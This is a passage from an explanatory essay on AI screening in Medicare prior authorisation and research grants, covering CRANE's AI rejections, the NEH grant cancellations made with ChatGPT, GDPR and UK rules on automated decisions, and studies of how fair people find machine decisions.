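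That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Even one minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours. Cigna disputed the reporting and said that the process used simple sorting software, covered common low-cost procedures, and applied only after patients had received their care. A simple rule can settle many claims correctly, but if the rule makes the decision, the doctor's signature only makes it look like a medical judgement.

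Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, is trying to prevent this in a pilot called WISeR. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have had to seek advance approval for certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, or face a review before Medicare pays. Private companies use AI to examine the requests. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) allows software to approve a request by itself but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal.

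CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists further safeguards. A company normally has three days to decide. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The company pays for each resubmission, which gives it a reason to get the first decision right. CMS audits the decisions, and a company earns nothing from a refusal that is reversed on appeal.

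The companies' pay works against these rules, because they receive a share of the money Medicare saves. The agency lowers the pay of companies with poor quality scores, but only by 5% to 10%, according to records the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) cites a government finding that the calculation is based on "requests that did not result in a paid claim", so a company may gain when a doctor gives up on a request.

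The clinicians seem to have changed many decisions in Texas. The company there initially approved about 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the others, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore reversed more than half of the initial refusals, which they would not have done if they were merely signing off on the company's decisions. The first pass also left them a great deal of work. These figures cover only a short period in one state.

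Elsewhere the process failed at other steps. The EFF records show that in Washington state, the contractor Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. CMS questioned its pattern of refusals and its blank decision letters. The New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter in early February, some for 23 days. The agency did notice problems and, Hanson reports, sent warnings to four of the six companies and threatened to withhold payment from one.

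A default approval protects people only if someone tells them about it. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told the agency before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the system worked. This was sensible because it spared patients from decisions by software that nobody had fully tested. Yet doctors still complained of long delays, and one had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that goes with a decision.

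Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that over the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections and nearly 20% fewer of the other treatments than expected from trends in the rest of the country. The gap narrowed after March. The researchers don't yet know whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

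### Why few appeals prove little

Appeal figures won't settle that question either. Under WISeR, a doctor can appeal only after performing the treatment and submitting a claim, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The figures therefore leave out patients who go without treatment after a refusal, doctors who resubmit until they get approval, and doctors who stop asking.

The number of successful appeals depends on how many decisions were wrong, how many of the people affected appealed, and how many of those appeals succeeded. Suppose one funder wrongly rejects 100 applicants and another wrongly rejects 10, and five applicants appeal in each case. If all the appeals succeed, both funders report five successful appeals, though the first made ten times as many mistakes.

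Few people appeal even when their chances are good. KFF found that in 2023 patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals by Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, and that the plans reversed 81.7% of the decisions appealed. If a reversal means that the refusal was wrong, the share of wrong refusals could be from about 10% to 98%, depending on how many of the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong. Some reversals, though, will reflect paperwork that arrived late. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal the refusals its doctors signed in bulk.

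Comparing appeals between similar groups is a little more informative. Members of Medicare Advantage plans file 93% of all appeals over coverage for skilled nursing facilities, although they make up about half of the Medicare market, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims*. A gap that large suggests the plans refuse this care more readily, but it can't show how many refusals were mistaken.

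Research funders often have even less evidence of wrongful rejections. Some, such as UKRI, don't hear appeals on merit, so appeals normally can't reveal that a proposal was wrongly rejected on merit. The cybersecurity applicants protested in public instead, which works better for a group with a shared grievance than for one person whose proposal was misread.

Referrals by the system and appeals by applicants catch different mistakes. The system can refer the case of an applicant who would never appeal, but it won't refer a case that it gets wrong with high confidence. An applicant may know what the software missed, but to appeal on those grounds she has to know that software rejected her, understand why, and believe that somebody will listen. Applicants with support from a university grants office will probably appeal more often, so a funder that relied on appeals alone would correct more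 of the mistakes made on their proposals than on other people's.

A funder could keep appeals manageable by asking applicants for 200 words that point to the passage the screen overlooked, and by giving each case to someone who hasn't handled it before. If the funder rejects 500 proposals and 100 applicants appeal, reviewing each appeal for 20 minutes would take about 33 hours, which belong in the same staff budget as the referrals.

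The same readers should also review a random sample of the 400 rejections that nobody appealed. Suppose they reverse 40% of the appeals. If they reverse 2% of the sample, only about eight of the 400 rejections were wrong. If they reverse 30% of the sample, about 120 were wrong, three times as many as the appeals revealed.

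## Whether applicants are owed a human decision

An applicant whose proposal was weak may still object that no person read it. Audits and appeals are meant to catch errors, so they don't address this objection. It was part of the controversy over the cybersecurity call, where Times Higher Education describes a backlash against "non-human review".

### What CRANE told its applicants

CRANE, a network of cybersecurity researchers led by Andrew Martin at Oxford, organised that call. It has £6 million from EPSRC, the part of UKRI that funds engineering, according to the University of Oxford's *New UKRI-funded network to bolster UK’s cyber security research ecosystem*. The call offered about £580,000 for short pilot projects, enough for eleven projects of the largest size allowed (CRANE, 2026). Proposals could run to 4,000 words, plus a budget and a letter from the applicant's institution. The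 suggested topics included ways to avoid automation bias and keep meaningful human control over AI.

The document did say that CRANE might use AI tools in the "initial assessment", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that members of the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. In September 2026 it emerged that AI had rejected half of the proposals before anyone read them.

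CRANE could argue that it had kept to the wording. The panel could still rank every proposal that reached it, and reviewers could still answer for every review they wrote. But a proposal that the AI removed got no review or ranking, so neither promise helped the person who wrote it. "Initial assessment" could mean a rejection or a summary for the reviewers, and most applicants would probably not have guessed that it meant a rejection.

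Other passages in the document are harder to reconcile with what happened. They say that reviewers and panel members will assess applications against the criteria, and that the panel will "identify applications that are not fundable". An applicant who read the whole document could reasonably have expected a person to decide whether her proposal was worth funding.

As of July 2026, UKRI's rules barred reviewers and panellists from using generative AI in their assessments except to refine their language, but did not mention networks that pass on UKRI money or software that rejects a proposal before it has a reviewer. CRANE had said only that its confidentiality and process norms would be "broadly consistent" with EPSRC's. In the month the rejections came to light, UKRI announced that it would run its own tests of AI assessment on past applications, and its chief executive promised to keep human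 judgement "at the heart of every decision". By then, a network it funded had already used AI on live applications. UKRI could close the gap in its rules by making them a condition of every grant that the recipient will pass on to others.

In October CRANE committed to redoing the review for all the applications, including those the AI had passed. That is fairer than rereading only the rejected half, because all the applicants are competing for the same £580,000. But some proposals the AI had passed could now lose, and the delay matters for projects that were due to start between October and December.

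The new review could also serve as an unusually complete audit of the AI if the reviewers don't know which proposals it rejected. CRANE told applicants it would keep a record of its decision-making until March 2030, so it should be possible to compare the AI's decisions with the reviewers'.

CRANE could have made its notice clearer by adding one sentence, such as "Software may reject your proposal without a person reading it, and you can ask for a person to look again." Some researchers would then have protested in June, before spending weeks writing.

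### How ChatGPT helped to cancel humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Experts had already reviewed these awards, so the case differs from screening new proposals. But the grantees sued, and the court records show in detail how officials used AI to choose which grants to cancel.

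The process began with a series of presidential orders against funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and related causes. The federal judge's decision in the case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), describes what followed. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as having a high, medium, low or no connection to these subjects. Two officials from DOGE, a cost-cutting office under the president, then took over. Neither had experience awarding grants or judging work in the humanities.

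One of the two, Justin Fox, searched the grants for words such as "indigenous", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted some into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". To find reasons for cancelling grants that NEH staff had rated as unconnected to DEI, he gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in fewer than 120 characters. According to a list of court exhibits from ACLS, an association of scholarly societies that brought one of the lawsuits, there were 1,162 descriptions. Fox did not define DEI for the model, and neither official read any of the applications.

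ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes, a project to recover ancient Jewish writings from damaged manuscripts, and a project to digitise old medical books with paper flaps. The officials also applied the DEI label to an anthology of Soviet Jewish writers' stories about the Holocaust, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*.

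McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred what the officials wanted and supplied it. The wording of the question alone may explain many of the answers, since most work in the humanities relates in some way to a people, a culture or an identity. It doesn't explain the answer about the plastics project, where the stated reason only described the research and added "#DEI".

NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, knew the field and reviewed the list, but the officials who gave it to him did not tell him that ChatGPT had supplied the reasons. He noticed that some of the grants showed no connection to DEI and emailed the officials to ask them to spare those, while conceding that it was "your decision". They refused, and DOGE then sent the cancellation letters with his name typed at the bottom. Only about 40 of the grants awarded under the previous president survived, most of them for archives such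 as the papers of George Washington.

McDonald caught mistakes that a tired or deferential reviewer might have missed, but this made no difference because he had no power to correct them. His name on the letters made the decisions look like the agency's own.

The grantees had no way to know this. Their letters cited the president's agenda and the agency's priorities, but did not mention ChatGPT or the reason it had generated for each project. In court, the government first handed over 27 documents as its complete record, and none of them showed any use of AI. It produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered it to. Few rejected applicants could afford a lawsuit to find out whether AI was involved in their rejection.

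In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the grantees' freedom of speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that the DOGE officials had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that if anyone had sorted projects by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", as PBS reports. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations and ordered it to withdraw the letters, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*. NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

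None of the three grounds gives a grantee the right to a human decision. Two people chose the grants, and their list would have raised the same constitutional problems if they had drawn it up by hand for the same reasons. The ruling is useful for screening because it bars an organisation from blaming its software for a decision the organisation acts on.

The law that governs NEH requires people to take part in considering new applications. The chairperson normally may not approve or reject one before receiving a recommendation from a council that includes 26 private citizens chosen for their knowledge of or commitment to the humanities. There are exceptions for grants of $30,000 or less and for cases where the council takes too long. A screen that rejected applications before the council had considered them would be hard to reconcile with that rule. But the rule applies only to NEH, and no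 general US federal law entitles people to a human decision.

### What European law requires

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, if a law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, she can still give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

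This covers a research grant only if the decision is about a person. The formal recipient of a grant is often a university, and the GDPR protects people, not organisations. But in *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. A named researcher's proposal and its score look much the same, particularly if the proposal includes her track record, as CRANE's had to.

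The effect on her must also be significant. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, adopted in 2018, gives the examples of being denied a job and being refused a university place. A fellowship that pays a researcher's salary is much like a job. A professor who is refused £10,000 for a side project has a much weaker case. One call can attract both kinds of applicant, since CRANE let early-career researchers request funding for their own salaries. A funder that doesn't want to sort applicants by how badly they need the money would do better to treat every rejection as significant.

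The Court of Justice addressed when a decision is "solely" automated in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving information from the agency, and SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and noted that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If the score didn't count as a decision, neither company would have to explain itself to the applicant, because the bank wouldn't know how the agency had reached the score and the agency would say that it hadn't decided anything.

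By the same reasoning, a funder can't escape Article 22 just by having an officer approve the software's rejections. If the officer confirms 99 of every 100, the score is probably decisive. Readers at "la Caixa" reinstated 38% of the flagged proposals in 2025, so it would be hard to call the rejections there solely automated. The court did not say how often a person must disagree before a score stops being decisive. A low rate of disagreement could also mean the software is good, so a funder would want other evidence of real review, such as the time spent on each case and the results for planted proposals.

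A funder that receives several hundred proposals would probably struggle to rely on the contract exception, especially if it used to read them all. The authorities' guidance accepts that an employer may need software to remove irrelevant applications, but the employer in its example receives tens of thousands for one job. The consent exception is also doubtful if applicants must either agree to the screening or not apply. Being able to opt out, as at "la Caixa", gives applicants more of a choice, but not opting out isn't explicit consent.

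When Article 22 applies, the applicant also has a right to an explanation of how the system reached its decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about another credit score, the Court of Justice held that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data. A funder with a list of rules could easily provide this. A funder whose models only compare new proposals with old ones would find it much harder, because nobody chose the criteria.

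### Britain's newer rules

Britain kept Article 22 after it left the EU, then replaced it in February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR. The old rule prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. The new one allows most of them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

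A stricter rule remains for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health information. If an applicant explains a gap in her publications by saying she had cancer, and the software reads that paragraph, the funder may unknowingly be making an automated decision based partly on her health. The funder could avoid this by removing such passages before screening, but a person would then have to allow for the gap later.

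Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider how far they reached the decision through profiling, which means using software to evaluate personal characteristics such as performance at work. The law does not otherwise define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about it. Green criticised earlier policies for calling for meaningful involvement without defining it, and that criticism therefore still largely applies.

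Under the EU authorities' guidance, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. McDonald had the competence but not the authority. An officer who has the authority but sees only the score and a two-line summary hasn't considered the relevant data.

CRANE's call closed on 31 July 2026, so the new British rules applied to it. If its rejections were significant decisions about individual researchers, the rules did not forbid CRANE to make them with AI, but required it to tell the rejected applicants about the automated decision and give them a way to reach a person. The call document's sentence about AI in initial assessment seems too vague to meet the first requirement, and the document mentions no way to challenge a rejection. Redoing the review gave the applicants the human intervention they may have been entitled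 to all along. The original rejections still count as made without human involvement, because a later review is a remedy for an automated decision and not part of making it.

### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements were due to apply to most listed uses from August 2026, but an amendment passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

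The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include research funding. It does include software that filters job applications, decides who gets into a university or vocational course, or judges whether people qualify for essential public benefits. Screening proposals for ordinary project grants falls outside these uses, but screening for a fellowship could fall within them if the winner becomes an employee or gains a place on a doctoral programme. Even then, a tool that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as checking the format of attachments, would normally be exempt unless it profiles people.

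| | Project grant to a university team | Fellowship that pays the applicant's salary |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Arguable, depending on how much the loss affects the researcher | Probably covered; solely automated rejection needs an exception |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Same uncertainty about the effect | Probably covered; automated rejection allowed with safeguards |
| EU AI Act, high-risk list | Not listed | Possibly covered as recruitment or admission |

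The gaps in the table exist partly because the people who wrote these laws had loans, jobs and benefits in mind, at a time when few funders were rejecting proposals by software. A researcher may therefore have a stronger legal claim to human attention when she applies for a credit card than when she applies for a £50,000 research grant. As an EU body, the ERC comes under a separate data protection regulation with an almost identical article on automated decisions, but its own principle against delegating evaluation goes further than the law requires.

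### If the machine were just as accurate

Legal rights of this kind are easiest to defend while software makes more mistakes than people do. Suppose instead that a screen rejected the same number of worthy proposals as human readers would. Software may be close to that level for a first review, since the best model tested by Thelwall and colleagues came close to matching an individual reviewer.

Some people think equal accuracy would settle the matter. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the case for such a right is weak, and that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would serve people better. On this view, a rejected chemist has a complaint if the process was careless, biased or more error-prone than it needed to be. Otherwise, she has lost a competition that most people lose. Human readers would spend hours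 on reviewing that they could spend on research, and they would make as many mistakes as the machine.

Lotteries give this argument some support. No person decides who wins a lottery or can give the losers a reason, yet most applicants to New Zealand's Explorer Grants accepted the use of a lottery. If people can accept a random draw, a human decision can't be the only process they regard as fair.

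Applicants can consistently accept a lottery but object to being rejected by an AI, because a lottery doesn't assess their work. The losers know that their proposals were as eligible as the winners', and in New Zealand a panel had already read them. An AI that rejects a proposal on merit is judging it, and people may want judgements to come from someone who can defend them.

The philosopher John Tasioulas makes a broader case in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), which is about replacing judges with AI. He argues that the debate has focused too much on whether the decisions would be correct and has neglected the process, including whether anyone can explain a decision and answer for it, and whether the people on both sides stand in a reciprocal relationship. He concludes that accurate decisions could still involve losses that accuracy figures don't measure, but he doesn't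 rule out AI ever replacing a judge.

The need for explanation and answerability is a weaker argument for human decisions in grants than in trials. A judge gives reasons in public and a higher court can overturn the ruling, whereas grant reviewers hardly answer to the applicants they turn down. An applicant would therefore lose less than a defendant would by being judged by a machine.

Reciprocity is a better fit, because peer review means judgement by people who do the same work, apply to the same funders and are held to the same standards. A biologist who rejects a proposal this year may have her own rejected next year, perhaps by the same applicant. Software is not in that position, so researchers have a reason to want peers involved that is unrelated to error rates. The same reason would count equally against rejection by a funder's administrative staff, which UKRI is about to test.

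Even if a model and human reviewers are equally accurate on average, the model's mistakes can also fall more often on the same people. A linguist whom one reviewer misjudges may do better with another reviewer next year, but a model may misjudge her each time she applies.

The humanities cancellations suggest another argument, which would hold even if ChatGPT had made no mistakes. Two officials who knew nothing about the subject obtained reasons for cancelling hundreds of grants without having to persuade anyone who did. If they had needed NEH's programme officers to read each file and write each reason, some officers might have refused, and others would have asked questions. McDonald's objection shows that this is realistic. A more accurate model would have applied the officials' test more faithfully, so better software does not protect against a bad instruction. Human involvement does,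 but only if the people involved can refuse and their refusal is binding.

This last argument requires enough people in the process who understand it and can stop it, but it doesn't require one of them to read every proposal. The arguments from reciprocity and from answering for a judgement do support having a person read each applicant's proposal. They are weakest for a completeness check, which involves no judgement to answer for, and strongest when a system rejects an applicant's idea as not good enough.

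### How applicants judge machine decisions

Most experiments on perceived fairness present volunteers with imaginary decisions about jobs, loans or court cases. Researchers who have spent a month on a proposal may react differently, but the findings still help to show what people object to.

In Min Kyung Lee's *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), people read about decisions made by a manager or by an algorithm. They considered the two about equally fair for assigning and scheduling work, but thought the algorithm less fair for hiring and evaluating performance. This suggests that few people would mind if software rejected a grant proposal for missing the deadline, but many would mind if it rejected one for lack of originality.

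*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports four laboratory experiments and a large one inside an organisation, in which people judged personnel decisions by algorithms to be less fair than identical decisions by humans. Participants assumed that the algorithm had overlooked qualities it couldn't measure and so had used less accurate information. People therefore object to machine decisions partly because they think them inaccurate. A funder might remove that part of the objection by publishing an audit of its system's accuracy, if applicants believed it.

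People also care about being heard. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked about 6,000 American adults to rate legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Respondents rated the human judge as fairer overall, but a hearing and an understandable decision narrowed the gap. They rated an AI judge that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Many grant applicants now face something like that human judge, an anonymous person who turns them down with little explanation and no chance to reply. A funder that used AI for the first sorting but let applicants respond before the decision became final might seem fairer than it does today.

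Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that people thought an algorithm fairer when it decided in their favour. This effect was stronger than the effect of telling them the algorithm was very biased against some groups. Complaints from rejected applicants and satisfaction among winners are therefore both poor evidence of whether a process was fair.

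*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of how customers react to companies' decisions. People were less pleased with an acceptance if it came from an algorithm, but who decided made less difference to their reaction to a rejection. The paper's explanation is that people like to take credit for a success, which is easier if a person chose them, and can find an excuse for a failure either way. This is evidence against assuming that a human rejection is much easier to bear. The finding may not carry over to research, where a rejection from peers can include advice that improves the next proposal.

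Opinions like these can't establish what applicants are owed. People might feel well treated by an officer who signs 300 rejections without reading them, as long as they believe she read theirs. A fair test would tell them what really happens. A funder could describe its screen plainly, including its error rate, and let each applicant choose between a decision by software within a week and one by a person within two months. If nearly everyone chose the software, it would be hard to argue that the funder was denying them something they valued. Neither choice could carry a penalty, and the funder would have to keep enough readers for everyone who asked for one.
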